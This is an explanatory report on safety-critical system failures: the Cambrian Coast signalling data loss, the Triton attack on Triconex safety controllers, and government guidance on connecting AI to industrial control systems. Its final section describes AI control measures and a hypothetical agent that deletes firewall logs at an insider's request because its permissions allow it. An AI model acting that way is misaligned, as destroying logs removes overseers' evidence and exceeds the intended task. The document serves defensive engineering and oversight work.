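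1. An identity became corrupted after 27 September, when the previous rollover had loaded all the restrictions correctly.
2. The standby server took over, read the corrupted entry, and its Operation thread stopped. Trains still received the right limits because the RBC had them in memory.
3. The RBC restarted on 19 October and lost its copy, and the stopped thread could not supply another.

The railway could therefore have run normally for up to three weeks with the fault already present. Any attempt to change a restriction would have produced an error message. RAIB could not confirm the corruption, because staff deleted the database and overwrote the server's logs while restoring the service. RAIB tested other explanations, but none matched what happened.

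After a rollover, the signallers had to compare the restrictions on the GEST terminal with a printed list beside it. If the two matched, the signallers clicked a button to let trains run again. Normally, the flags that mark restrictions on the screen turn red when GEST loses contact with the RBC and then disappear. They come back in green one at a time, as GEST loads and verifies each restriction. If the Operation thread has stopped, the flags all reappear together, already green, but nobody had asked the signallers to watch for this.

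The Operation thread sent data to the terminal only when something had changed. After the thread stopped, the terminal received no updates and continued to show the list from before the restart. The software should also have disabled the button if the RBC's restrictions did not match, but it enabled the button instead. The signallers compared their printed list with the out-of-date screen, found that the two matched, and authorised normal working at about 23:19.

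The only warning of the fault would have been the words "unknown exception", shown briefly on a screen inside the server's cabinet when the Operation thread stopped. The cabinet is in a room where nobody normally works, and neither the signallers' training nor the user manual mentioned the message.

### How the loss came to light

Passenger services began at 07:17 the next morning. The first three drivers over the affected line reported nothing, although the rules required them to read about the restrictions in a weekly notice and report any that were missing from the display. The fourth train was the 08:52 from Machynlleth to Pwllheli. At about 10:02 it passed through the 30 km/h restriction between Barmouth and Llanaber at about 80 km/h, and its driver then reported that the display was wrong.

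A signalling technician discovered that the RBC was not sending restrictions to any train. He restarted the RBC at about 10:11, then the GEST server, then the RBC again, but the restrictions did not load. At about 11:51, after more attempts, he called the supplier's support engineer. On the engineer's advice he deleted the database, and staff re-entered the restrictions by hand. A test train then ran slowly through the area while its driver confirmed that each restriction appeared. Signallers and drivers used spoken and written instructions until normal working resumed at 15:50.

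The weekly notice did not depend on GEST, so it gave drivers an independent check. The check was weak because only one driver in four reported a problem, and only after his train had passed through the restriction. RAIB notes that railway staff rely heavily on the speeds ERTMS displays, and that this reliance may override what they remember from the notices.

### The missing assurance evidence

The RBC was designed to SIL 4 and GEST to SIL 2. For continuous operation, SIL 2 allows a dangerous failure rate a hundred times higher than SIL 4. The European specification required ERTMS to keep trains below their permitted speed at SIL 4 and made no exception for temporary restrictions. After every restart, however, the SIL 4 RBC depended on data from the SIL 2 GEST. The supplier, Ansaldo STS (now part of Hitachi STS), planned for the signallers' check to make up the difference. This resembles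 Biba's ring policy, with the signallers doing the validation.

A second check reduces risk greatly only if it is independent of whatever it checks. Suppose, for illustration, that GEST fails to load the restrictions after one restart in 1,000, and that signallers overlook missing restrictions one time in 100. If the two failures are independent, both happen at one restart in 100,000, or about once in 9,000 years at 11 restarts a year. But if the fault that stops the upload also leaves the old restrictions on the screen, even careful signallers can't tell that the upload failed. The combined failure then happens at one restart in 1,000, or about once in 90 years.

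Ansaldo STS engineers in France wrote the software requirements, and colleagues in Spain adapted an existing Spanish product to meet them. The requirements said that the terminal must show the restrictions currently held by the RBC, but not that this information had to travel separately from the upload. RAIB thinks the Spanish team probably did not know that it had to, and the team used the Operation thread for both the upload and the display.

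The hazard log, the project's record of dangers and the measures against them, included a requirement that the displayed data always agree with the data from the RBC, but the test meant to verify this did not check it. Ansaldo STS could not produce any analysis of what would happen if a single thread failed.

GEST also had no generic product safety case, the document used to argue that a reusable product meets its safety target under stated conditions. The Cambrian project relied instead on work for the high-speed line between Paris and Strasbourg, but that line's version of GEST was still in development. In a safety report that Network Rail countersigned, Ansaldo STS stated that the French version met its safety requirements at SIL 2 but did not mention that its design was unfinished.

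Lloyd's Register Rail, the independent safety assessor, placed the lack of an independent assessment of the French version in its most serious category of finding and asked for evidence. Ansaldo STS replied that its French client, the national railway company SNCF, had not required a product safety case, and supplied SNCF's review of the wider signalling system instead. Lloyd's Register Rail accepted this and closed the finding.

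The French project later moved its temporary restrictions into non-volatile memory because its signallers had no GEST terminal and would have had to ask the track maintenance staff to verify the restrictions after every restart. The change was meant to save this work, but it also removed the weakness that would cause the Cambrian failure. Ansaldo STS could have made the same change at Machynlleth while the system was in service, but considered it unnecessary because the Cambrian signallers were already checking the screen.

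Hitachi STS told RAIB that a product safety case would have been impossible because GEST ran on commercially available hardware and software. The company had instead put the safety analysis into a broader document. That document did not identify how reliable the storage and reloading of restrictions needed to be, and RAIB concluded that it was an inadequate substitute. Using commercial components seems a reason for more analysis, since the database that probably became corrupted was one of them.

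Network Rail also missed these problems in its review. It had little experience of ERTMS and had not asked its review groups or the independent assessor to examine GEST's detailed requirements critically.

### A display of stored data and a check of data in use

The GEST screen showed the last information the Operation thread had sent it. Checking whether trains were getting the restrictions required looking at the data leaving the RBC or arriving in a cab. As with a one-way link, a reliable check also needs an alarm if the data stops arriving. According to RAIB, either a separate path from the RBC to the screen or a monitor on the Operation thread would have prevented the loss.

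Staff at Machynlleth had two other ways to check. They differ from the GEST terminal in where they get their information:

| Method | What it reads | Depends on the Operation thread to report the RBC's data? |
|---|---|---|
| GEST terminal | The last data the server sent to it | Yes |
| Maintenance data logger | Traffic on the control centre's internal data lines | No |
| Test train | The limits that arrive in the cab | No |

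Running a test train is the most complete check because it includes the radio link and the equipment on the train. However, this takes a long time and only confirms the speed restrictions on the day of the run.

### The manual check and the permanent repair

Shortly after the incident, a new instruction at Machynlleth required staff to enter every restriction by hand after a rollover and to run a test train before normal service resumed. A later version replaced this with a second, deliberate restart. Staff check that the restrictions load during this restart, then verify them independently with the data logger. Maintenance staff also check every day that trains are receiving them.

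According to Stewart (2024), in *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line*, a letter from the Office of Rail and Road (ORR), the railway regulator, the RBC now stores temporary restrictions in non-volatile memory and recovers them at SIL 4 after a restart. This permanent repair came into use in May 2022, more than four and a half years after the incident.

The manual check was available almost immediately, and it works whatever the reason for the missing data, which was useful when nobody could be certain what had gone wrong. But it protects trains only if staff carry it out after every rollover, including one near midnight with trains waiting. At the 2017 rate, there would have been about 50 rollovers before the permanent repair. If staff skipped the check once in 1,000 times, the illustrative rate used earlier for procedures, the chance of at least one omission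 would be about 5%. The true number of rollovers was probably lower, because a software update in March 2019 removed the cause of one of the more common types of rollover. An omission would also do harm only if the upload failed at the same restart.

Non-volatile memory is the better protection against this failure because it removes the need to reload the data. It does not ensure that the data is correct. If a signaller enters 80 instead of 30, the memory will preserve the mistake through every restart. It also does not by itself give the GEST screen a separate source of information. A daily check of what trains receive is therefore still worthwhile, as a kind of proof test.

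The signallers' manual check had also delayed the better solution. Ansaldo STS had it working on the French line, but rejected it for Wales because the manual check seemed to be enough.

### The five recommendations

RAIB made five recommendations. The table gives their status, as reported in Stewart and three earlier letters with the same title: ORR (2020), ORR (2021) and Stewart (2023).

| Recommendation | Responsible | Status |
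|---|---|---|
| 1. Introduce a mandatory safety assurance procedure for buying or modifying safety-critical software | Network Rail | Closed, March 2023 |
| 2. Review how the company designs, validates and documents such software, including separate data paths and responses to corrupt data | Hitachi STS | Implemented by December 2020 |
| 3. Improve how the railway records software failures and shares the lessons | Network Rail | Closed, March 2024 |
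| 4. Preserve the data that investigators need after a failure on the Cambrian lines | Network Rail, with Hitachi STS | Implemented by May 2021, with a data-capture procedure and a checklist for RBC resets |
| 5. Ensure at SIL 4 that the RBC has the correct restrictions after a rollover | Hitachi STS | In use since May 2022; closed, March 2024 |

"Closed" means ORR plans no further action unless it learns that the information it received was inaccurate. Only the fifth recommendation changed how the Cambrian signalling handles restrictions. The first two are more general, and their success is harder to judge because it depends on whether Network Rail and Hitachi STS find a shared thread, or something similar, in a future system before it enters service.

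### Grading data by the harm it could do

The Cambrian restrictions show how data can go without the assurance that software receives. Engineers validated the permanent speed limits when they commissioned the line in 2011, and those limits stayed in the RBC afterwards. The seven temporary restrictions did not exist until at least three years later, so assessors in 2011 could not have checked their values. They could only have checked how future restrictions would reach trains, and the evidence for that was incomplete.

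SCSC's *Data Safety Initiative*, the page of its data guidance working group, says that current safety standards and practices do not deal with data sufficiently. The Cambrian case supports the criticism of practices more than that of standards. The European specification already required SIL 4 quality in handling data about the railway network, but the project did not carry that requirement through to the GEST software.

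The latest edition of the guidance, SCSC's *Data Safety Guidance* (2026), has engineers list the data in a system and decide which properties of each item matter for safety. It offers 24 properties to choose from. Several apply to the copies of the restrictions at Machynlleth:

| Copy | Condition after the restart | Property lost |
|---|---|---|
| GEST database | An identity was probably corrupted | Integrity: the data is correct and unaltered |
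| RBC memory | No temporary restrictions | Completeness: nothing is missing |
| GEST terminal | The list from before the restart | Timeliness: the data is as up to date as required |

The list on the terminal accurately recorded the restrictions the signallers wanted, but it did not match those the RBC held, so the two need to be considered separately.

Engineers then link each item and property to the harm that losing it could cause, and assign a data safety assurance level. SCSC defines this as the "level of rigour with which relevant data properties should be demonstrated". Unlike a SIL, it does not correspond to a band of failure rates. In SCSC (2020), an earlier edition, the level comes from a risk matrix, with separate definitions of severity and likelihood.

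On the Cambrian line, losing the speed restrictions from the RBC could lead to a death at a crossing, so there would need to be strong evidence that they were all present after a restart. Losing the GEST event log would make an investigation harder but would not by itself endanger a train, so weaker evidence would be enough. The terminal's list of restrictions would need evidence nearly as strong as the RBC's, because the signallers used it to decide whether trains could run.

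Engineers also have to apply the data's level at each stage of the design and test that the system meets it. The Cambrian project had recognised the danger of a wrong display but did not test for it properly. Grading the data might not have revealed that one thread handled both the upload and the display. An engineer would still have had to trace both paths through the software, although the guidance does call for an analysis of how components affect each other's data.

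The 2026 edition adds a principle that engineers must maintain the evidence whenever a system or its data changes or is reused elsewhere. GEST had gone from a Spanish high-speed line to a French project and then to Wales. Under this principle, engineers on the Welsh project would have had to check whether its circumstances still matched those on which the original evidence was based. The guidance is voluntary unless a standard, a regulator or a company's own rules adopt it. Its first draft appeared in 2014, three years after the Cambrian signalling entered service.

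## A petrochemical plant: the safety controllers left open to reprogramming in 2017

In August 2017, emergency shutdown controllers stopped part of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia, although the operators could see nothing wrong. Investigators found that intruders had been trying to reprogram the controllers, using malware that researchers call Triton or Trisis. Each controller has a key switch that can block reprogramming, but someone had left the switches in the position that allows it.

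The failures at Davis-Besse, Hatch and Machynlleth were accidents, whereas Triton was the first publicly known malware designed to target an industrial safety system. E&E News identified the targeted plant as Petro Rabigh, a refining and chemical complex on the Red Sea, but *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (Jeffries, Saravia and colleagues, 2022) states that no third party had confidently identified the victim. The U.S. Department of Justice's 2022 announcement, *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns*, states that prosecutors accused an employee of a Russian defence ministry research institute of taking part in the attack. The charges remain allegations unless a court convicts him.

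### What a safety instrumented system does

A chemical plant usually has two control systems. The basic process control system keeps temperatures, pressures and flows where the operators want them. The safety instrumented system automatically shuts equipment down if a reading becomes dangerous. It consists of sensors, controllers that run the safety logic, and devices such as valves that carry out the shutdown. At the Saudi plant, the safety controllers supervised burners, among other tasks, and a failure could, at worst, have released toxic hydrogen sulphide.

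The controllers were Triconex units made by Schneider Electric. According to *TRISIS Malware* (2017), a report by the industrial security company Dragos, each has three processors that run the same logic and vote on the result. If one disagrees with the other two, the controller takes that processor out of service.

Voting protects against a fault in one processor but not against a wrong limit loaded into all three. The stored logic is therefore a protected resource, like the example plant's database of safety limits.

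Dragos thought an intruder who could change the logic was more likely to cause a needless shutdown than an explosion. To cause damage, the intruder would have to know which limits mattered in that process and whether a relief valve or other physical device would still prevent harm.

### The workstation, the network and the key

Engineers write the safety logic on an engineering workstation, an ordinary Windows computer with the manufacturer's programming software, and send the logic to the controllers over a network. The US government advisory *Schneider Electric Triconex Tricon (Update B)* (ICS-CERT, 2018) repeats Schneider's instruction never to connect that workstation to any network except the safety network.

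Dark Reading's *Triton/Trisis Attack Was More Widespread Than Publicly Known* (2019) reported that Julian Gutmanis, who helped investigate the attack, said the plant had a secure design "on paper" but found that the buffer network between the office and plant networks was badly configured. The intruders got through it, and investigators found remote desktop sessions running from the office network to the engineering workstations. Jeffries and colleagues also concluded that the plant had not properly separated its safety network. The path from the office to the safety controllers was therefore an unrated connection.

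The last barrier was the controller's key, which has to be in the Program position rather than Run for the controller to accept program changes from the workstation. Dragos reported that the key was in Program while the plant was operating, and ICS-CERT stated in its advisory that the malware needed it there to deploy successfully. According to E&E News, the intruders compromised at least six controllers and could overwrite only those left in Program.

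The controller's built-in software also had two vulnerabilities, which Schneider and US government investigators found after Dragos had said in its first report that the malware exploited no inherent vulnerability in Schneider's products. A corrected version of the software came out in June 2018.

### The shutdowns of June and August

The first warning came on a Saturday in June 2017, when a controller shut down part of the plant for no apparent reason. Schneider examined the equipment, found no fault and returned it. Gutmanis called this investigation "insufficient" because it treated the shutdown as an equipment failure and left the intruders in the network for another two months.

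Accounts differ on how much Schneider could have known. E&E News reported that Schneider's specialists ran tests at the plant. Schneider told Dark Reading that it was not on site in June, and that the customer had removed the main processors and sent them to a laboratory in California. Disconnecting the power had cleared their memory, so the laboratory could only check whether they performed their safety function. That test could not show which program they had been running a week earlier. If Schneider's account is right, the normal way of returning a faulty part destroyed the evidence, much as deleting the database did at Machynlleth.

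The second shutdown came at 7:43 p.m. on 4 August, according to E&E News. Dark Reading gives 7 August, but Darknet Diaries, a podcast about computer crime, describes a Friday night, which fits 4 August. This time, six controllers were involved. Engineers found unusual traffic between the office network and the plant's workstations, and investigators then found the malware. The plant was down for more than a week.

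The controllers had shut the process down because their redundant processors compared their application code and the comparison failed, according to the security company FireEye, as reported in Automation World's *Cyber Attack Hits Safety System in Critical Infrastructure*. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) attributes the anomaly to bugs in the malware. The intruders had apparently wanted to keep their access undetected.

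The controllers therefore failed safely, as designed, but the plant was also lucky, because comparing the processors offers much less protection against a change that is identical in all of them.

### Why people leave the key in Program

According to Darknet Diaries, the walk from the control room to the controllers takes ten minutes. To change the program properly, an engineer walks out to turn the key, walks back to send the change, and then makes the same round trip to turn the key back. That is 40 minutes of walking for a change that may take five minutes to send. The podcast blames laziness for the key being left turned, but the walking makes this shortcut very tempting, especially during a week with many small changes.

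Leaving the key in Program also causes no visible problems, because the controller still monitors the plant and can still shut it down, as it did in August. According to Dragos' *Value of PLC Key Switch Monitoring to Keep Critical Systems More Secure*, the engineers and technicians who maintained controllers understood the switch, but operating staff had largely ignored its position until this attack.

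### What the key guarantees

The key combines an automatic barrier with a procedural one. While the key is in Run, the controller automatically rejects program changes, even if an intruder has complete control of the workstation. The procedural part is that someone has to return the key to Run after each change.

To illustrate how much depends on that last step, suppose engineers change the program once a month and each change takes an hour. The table shows how long the controller would accept changes in a year of 8,760 hours.

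| What happens to the key | Hours open to changes | Share of the year |
|---|---|---|
| Returned to Run every time | 12 | 0.14% |
| Forgotten once, with an alarm that someone answers 12 hours later | 24 | 0.27% |
| Forgotten once, and found at the next monthly change | 741 | 8.5% |
| Always left in Program | 8,760 | 100% |

An alarm is inexpensive and makes a key accidentally left in the position that allows reprogramming much less dangerous. ICS-CERT, the FBI and Schneider Electric's *Legacy Triconex Product Vulnerabilities* (2020) all recommend displaying one on operators' screens. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2017) adds that staff should remove the key and secure it. The FBI also recommends that plants formally control changes to the key's position and audit the physical keys.

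The alarm still depends partly on procedure because someone has to respond. If the key stays in Program for weeks, operators will get used to the alarm and will no longer be able to use it to tell a forgotten key from routine work. The alarm also needs a reliable path to the control room. Prosecutors allege that the attackers designed Triton to make the plant appear to be operating normally, so a lamp wired directly to the switch would be more reliable than a message sent over a network the intruders might control.

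A hardware interlock can remove the need for a response. A timed relay, for example, could disconnect the workstation two hours after someone turns the key to Program. In the table's example, forgetting once to turn the key back would then add one hour of exposure instead of 729. Another possible design is a lock that releases the key only in Run, so nobody can return the key to the office while the controller is still open to changes.

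None of this helps if an intruder on the workstation waits for an authorised change. While the key is in Program, the controller accepts programs from the workstation whether the engineer or the intruder sent them. One security executive told Dark Reading that the attackers had been in the company's network since 2014, so they could easily have waited a month. The workstation also needs to be isolated, and someone should compare the program in the controller with the approved copy after each change.

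Setting the key to Run also does not prevent every attack. Dragos' *Ethernet Vulnerabilities in Safety Instrumented Systems (SIS)* describes defects in the module that connects Triconex controllers to a network. An attacker could use these defects even with the key in Run to disrupt the safety system or to prepare a later change to its logic.

Sensors and valves need protection too. If an intruder changes the settings of a pressure transmitter, it can send a false reading to a controller whose own program is intact. *Project 12 Safety Instrumentation Final Report* (Tinnel and Lindqvist, 2021) describes tests of such instruments for an oil and gas industry consortium. The testers assumed that an attacker had taken over the computer that manages the instruments. They bypassed software write protection with little effort, and only a hardware switch on the device fully prevented unauthorised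 changes. Just 33% of the devices in the sample had one. The tests did not cover controllers, but they are a good reason to check whether any "write-protected" setting is protected by a physical switch or by software.

### One network or two

The plant's safety controllers would have been harder to reach if they had shared no network with other systems. Engineers had argued for years before the attack about how far to separate safety from ordinary control. The 61508 Association's *Integrated and Separate?* (2017) describes four designs, and Jamal and Daniels compare a similar set in *The impact of safety instrumented system isolation*. Jamal worked at Petro Rabigh and Daniels at Saudi Aramco, one of Petro Rabigh's owners.

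| Design | What safety and control share | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air-gapped | No data connection | A fault or intruder in the control system has no network path to safety | Staff move records and updates on USB drives and watch two sets of screens |
| Interfaced | A simple direct link between controllers | Operators see important safety readings on their usual screens | Engineers must go to the safety system for full diagnostics |
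| Integrated | A network, and sometimes a workstation | Full diagnostics at lower cost | An intruder on the control network may reach the safety controllers |
| Common | The controller itself | Least separate equipment | Independence is hard to demonstrate |

One argument for integration is that it saves money, since one network needs less wiring and support, and one supplier's tools can program both systems. Another is safety. Luis Duran of the equipment maker ABB, quoted in Automation World's *Process Automation*, said, "We cannot be blind about what's happening in the safety system." After a shutdown, engineers want one list of events in order, so they can see whether a pump failed before or after a valve closed. If the systems keep separate records, someone has to combine them by hand.

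Jamal and Daniels add that isolation can weaken security over time. Staff have two sets of defences to maintain and may neglect the isolated one because they assume nothing can reach it.

The main reason to separate the control system from the safety system is to avoid common failures, in which one cause disables both. Suppose, for illustration, that the control system fails dangerously once in 10 years and the safety system fails to respond one time in 1,000. If the failures are independent, an accident happens about once in 10,000 years. If one control failure in 100 also disables the safety system, an accident happens about once in 900 years. A small amount of sharing can therefore cancel most of the benefit of a very reliable safety controller.

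People can also cause common failures. The 61508 Association warns that in integrated designs the same team may build and maintain both systems, and may repeat a mistake in both. Suppliers answer that they use different hardware and software for the two and have independent bodies certify the result. But certifying the product does not determine how a particular plant will connect it. Menze notes in *Functional Safety* that operators struggle to identify the shared components without outside help.

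IEC 61511, the process industry's version of IEC 61508, allows a plant to use a shared network instead of an air gap if it can demonstrate enough independence between the control and safety systems. Clause 11.2.4 calls for the control system to be "separate and independent", but only as far as protecting the safety system requires, according to ProcessOnline's *Integrating control and safety*. The standard also requires a security risk assessment, according to *IEC 62443 Flows into IEC 61511*, and write protection on safety devices, according to Tinnel and Lindqvist. Jamal and Daniels consider a fully open shared network non-compliant.

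Integration is useful mostly because other systems can read the safety system's data, but the danger at the Saudi plant came from access that allowed reprogramming. Dragos describes a firewall that separates the two. It lets the control system read safety data but blocks the programming service, and the engineering workstation sits on the protected side. Engineers then have to go to that workstation to change the safety logic, which should change much less often than ordinary control logic. For applications that need the safety system's data, the FBI recommends a one-way link.

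A one-way link out of the safety system does not suit every existing design. In the interfaced systems that Jamal and Daniels describe, operators also send requests to the safety system, for example to reset it after a shutdown or to bypass a safety function during maintenance. A plant that installs a one-way link must give operators another way to make those requests, such as a panel wired directly to the safety controller.

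## Connecting AI to industrial control systems: the joint government guidance of December 2025

On 3 December 2025, nine government agencies from seven countries published joint advice on connecting AI to operational technology (OT), the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its Australian counterpart wrote it with the other seven. The advice, CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), is for owners and operators of critical infrastructure and focuses on machine learning, language models and AI agents.

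Engineers could inspect and test the fixed logic in the Saudi plant's safety controllers, but comparable evidence is much harder to produce for an AI tool. The agencies warn that AI systems may not meet the safety standards of critical infrastructure, and that international technical standards for AI mostly concern ordinary IT. A connection from an AI tool to a plant's controls therefore usually starts out unrated. The agencies advise operators to ask first whether an established technology would do the job. For operators who still want AI, much of the advice is about limiting what it can reach and the consequences of its errors.

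### Where AI sits in a plant

The agencies use the Purdue levels to describe where operators use AI or might use it:

| Purdue level | Equipment | Examples of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and actuators | Supplying data to train models |
| 1 | Controllers | Small pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or maintain a known safe state |
| 2 | Operators' supervisory systems | Models that detect early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators |
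| 3 | Site-wide systems, such as the historian | Models that predict maintenance needs or make recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Language models and agents that improve workflows, and joint analysis of plant and office data |

Predictive models are typically used at levels 0 to 3, and language models at levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from the plant. This describes common practice, and the agencies do not prohibit other arrangements. A tool's level also doesn't determine how much harm it can do. A language model on the business network is dangerous if it holds a token that lets it change settings at level 2.

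Some suppliers now build AI into OT devices, which may need an internet connection to work. A plant that replaces a worn-out device could therefore end up connected to the supplier's servers without planning to adopt AI. The agencies want contracts to require suppliers to disclose AI features. They also advise operators to ask whether a product can run without a continuous connection, and to keep control over when its AI features are on.

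### Language models and safety decisions

In their firmest statement about language models, CISA and its partners write in a table of risks that these models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions for OT environments", because AI may be too unreliable to make critical decisions independently and can invent plausible but false information.

The agencies also note that language models are hard to audit, because it is difficult to find out why they produced a particular output. They add that developers usually build in some randomness, so the same question can get different answers. By contrast, a proof test of a conventional safety function is informative because the equipment should behave the same way next time. Turning off the randomness would make a language model more repeatable, but its answers could still be wrong.

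"Almost certainly" allows for exceptions, and the sentence is about making decisions, not giving advice. Elsewhere the agencies list better decision-making and maintenance scheduling among the possible benefits of language models. But advice can effectively determine a decision. If an engineer asks an assistant which relief valves are due for testing and it leaves one out, that valve goes untested because of the assistant, even though the engineer made the decision.

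### One maintenance tool, three designs

The agencies prefer "push-based" designs, in which the plant sends data out and the AI system gets no persistent access to the control network. If the data has to reach a business network, they recommend one-way transfer and an audited staging area.

The practical differences are easier to see in an example. Suppose a refinery wants an AI tool to advise on pump maintenance. The tool runs on the business network and uses vibration, bearing temperature and motor current to estimate when a bearing will wear out. The readings are on a live data server in the control network, which also supplies the operators' screens. The refinery could connect the tool in three ways, all of which people might call "read-only":

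| | Query the live server | Read a copy pushed to an intermediate network | Read a copy sent over a one-way link |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the tool can read | Anything its account permits, up to the present moment | Only what the plant sends, as of the last transfer | Only what the plant sends, as of the last transfer |
| What it can change | Nothing if the account is really read-only, but possibly plant settings if it is not | At most, the copy | At most, the copy |
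| What it can interrupt | The live server and the operators' screens | The copy, and possibly the program that sends it | The copy |
| An intruder's path from the tool to the plant | Through the live server | Through a flaw in the firewall or the sending program | None through the link |

**Querying the live server.** Protection depends almost entirely on the server's permission settings. Some data servers also pass commands to controllers, so one wrong setting could let a monitoring account change how a pump runs. *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology*, a guide that CISA published in April 2026 with four other US departments and agencies, suggests setting read and write permissions for individual data points. Zero trust means checking each request for access instead of trusting whatever is already inside the network. With permissions set for each data point, the refinery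 could limit the tool to reading three values for each pump.

Reading data can also disrupt a system. The April guide warns that ordinary network scanning may knock an old device offline. A maintenance tool can likewise overload a server. If the tool normally requests readings once a minute and a bug makes it request them 50 times a second, the server gets 3,000 times as many queries. In the December document, a fictional assessment of an AI tool for generator maintenance requires that data collection use no more than 80% of the network's bandwidth. That requirement protects the network only if something enforces it, such as a rate limit on the server.

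An intruder who takes over the tool's computer may not need the tool's account at all, just as Slammer needed no login.

**Reading a pushed copy.** Every minute, a program in the control network copies selected readings to a second server in the intermediate network, and the tool queries that server. The firewall blocks any connection that starts outside the plant. If the tool sends too many queries, it slows down only the second server.

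Some traffic still flows in the other direction, because the sending program receives acknowledgements. An intruder who controls the second server could send malformed replies that exploit a flaw in the program. A more ordinary problem is that the second server stops answering and unsent readings pile up until they fill a disk in the plant. The sending program should therefore discard old readings when its queue is full.

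If the AI tool reads a copy of the data sent over a one-way link, no reply can cross the link, so neither problem can arise. This arrangement is less flexible, though. If the tool flags a possible bearing fault and more detailed vibration data would help, someone inside the plant has to arrange to send it. The agencies also suggest monitoring an AI tool's performance on the operators' existing screens, but an outward-only link can't carry the results back to those screens. The refinery could instead put a separate display in the control room, connected only to the business network.

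A pushed copy and a one-way link both fit the agencies' advice, which does not require special hardware. Live queries fit it badly, and they are also unnecessary here because bearings usually wear over weeks, so a minute-old reading is nearly as useful as a live one. A tool that had to react within a second would be a harder case.

None of the designs keeps the exported data secret. The agencies note that collecting operational data in one place can help an attacker plan more targeted damage, and that a model may retain readings it was trained on. The refinery should send the pump readings but not the wiring diagrams.

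### Errors that staff carry back

A one-way link stops the tool from sending anything to the plant, but people still read its advice and act on it. If the tool estimates that a bearing has 60 days left, a planner may postpone the repair, and the pump may seize in two weeks. If the tool recommends raising the vibration level at which the pump trips, an engineer may enter the new limit with valid credentials. Biba's strict policy would not let the engineer read the tool's advice, but the network equipment cannot stop the engineer from reading it.

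This is a serious objection to treating read-only access as harmless, and CISA and its partners partly answer it. They advise putting an AI tool's recommendations through the plant's existing process for reviewing and approving changes, known as change management. They want operators to learn when the tool tends to fail, log its inputs and outputs, and look for outliers in its predictions. They also want staff trained to check its output against other evidence, such as a separate vibration sensor or their own senses.

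The April guide describes a thorough change review in which engineers check whether the change is technically sound, and separate reviews cover safety, operations, maintenance and the physical limits of the equipment. Management then authorises the change, so several people would have to approve an unwise new trip limit before it took effect. Staff back up the system before and after making the change.

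But if the tool reports that a pump is healthy, nobody proposes a change, so there is nothing to review. The fictional generator assessment also omits the risk that the tool misses a failure. Its goal is to detect failures 30 days in advance, but the only risk it lists is replacing equipment too early.

Suppose the tool misses one developing failure in ten and a technician with a handheld vibration meter misses one in five. If the technician checks every pump regularly and the errors are independent, they both miss about one failure in 50. If the technician checks only the pumps the tool flags, at least one failure in ten goes undetected, because nobody checks the pumps the tool missed.

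False alarms also weaken the human check. The agencies advise comparing false positives with how often real faults occur. Suppose the refinery has 400 pumps, four of which will fail in the next month. A tool that catches 90% of failing pumps and wrongly flags 5% of healthy ones will flag about 23 pumps, about 20 of them healthy. After opening up a dozen healthy pumps, staff may reasonably stop trusting the tool.

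The agencies acknowledge that heavy reliance on AI can erode people's manual skills and lead them to miss safety information that the AI missed. They suggest asking for outputs that explain the tool's reasoning, but say it is an open question whether current explanation techniques are adequate for OT. A convincing explanation could make things worse if it discourages someone from taking a reading with the vibration meter, much as the out-of-date screen reassured the Cambrian signallers.

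The refinery can limit the damage without relying on anyone's judgment of the tool. The pump's vibration trip can work independently of the tool and keep its setting whatever the tool recommends. The refinery could also let the tool bring a repair forward but never postpone it past a fixed maximum interval. This would give up some of the savings from avoiding unnecessary maintenance, which are one reason to buy such a tool.

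### Human approval and active control

The December document distinguishes "passive" AI, which makes recommendations, from "active" AI, which directly influences the process. The agencies advise limiting active control without a human in the loop, but do not forbid it, because problems can escalate before operators notice. If AI updates the control logic, they recommend using safety thresholds, other sensors or changes in the plant's state to decide when a person must intervene. Those triggers are most useful if the AI cannot alter them.

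Human approval works only if operators have time to review each change. A control room can probably manage the 24 approvals a day needed for an AI tool that proposes one change an hour. If the tool proposes one every 10 seconds, it needs 8,640 approvals a day, and operators will soon click "yes" without reading. Fast control needs an automatic limit instead. For example, a conventional controller could reject any pump speed from the AI that is outside a tested range.

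*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) is stricter about agents. Australia's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) wrote it with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. They advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access to critical systems. They also say that designers or operators, not the agent, must decide which actions need human approval.

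In one of the agencies' examples, a company gives an agent broad write access so that it can install software updates. An insider without special privileges asks it to apply a security patch and "clean up" the firewall logs, and the agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow this. An agent that decides for itself when to ask for approval might well treat the deletion as routine maintenance and proceed without asking. Under the agencies' advice, a person would have to review a request to delete logs before the agent could act on it.

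In the refinery, an agent that drafts a work order for a pump inspection would probably count as low-risk, but one that changes the pump's trip limit would not, even with a confirmation box. The cases in between are harder to classify. For example, an agent that reschedules inspections determines how long a damaged pump keeps running, even though rescheduling looks like office work.

### Fallback and planned disconnection

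CISA and its partners want plants to be able to return to conventional automation or manual operation if an AI-enabled process fails. They advise operators to decide in advance how badly the AI must perform before they stop using it, and to include steps for bypassing or replacing it in their safety procedures and incident plans.

For the maintenance tool, the fallback is an ordinary inspection schedule. The refinery must still keep that schedule up to date and have people who can recognise a bad bearing without the tool. If it cut its inspection team because the tool made the team seem unnecessary, it has a schedule but few people to carry it out.

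Even when the AI is working, it can become unavailable because the plant has cut its outside connections. *CI Fortify* (2025), from ASD's ACSC, encourages Australian operators to prepare to isolate vital OT for three months while keeping critical services running. CISA started a programme of the same name in May 2026. Its planning assumptions, as quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, are that in a conflict outside connections will be unreliable and attackers will already have some access to the OT network. In *CISA's CI Fortify Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience*, the law firm Crowell & Moring reads the programme as a warning that remote monitoring and cloud-hosted tools may both be unavailable for weeks to months.

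If a plant were isolated for three months, a tool outside the plant that predicts failures 30 days ahead, the goal in the generator assessment, would leave it with forecasts for only the first month. Running the tool inside the plant could avoid this gap if the tool can work without contacting its supplier. The tool would then be closer to the controls, so the plant would need to separate it from them.

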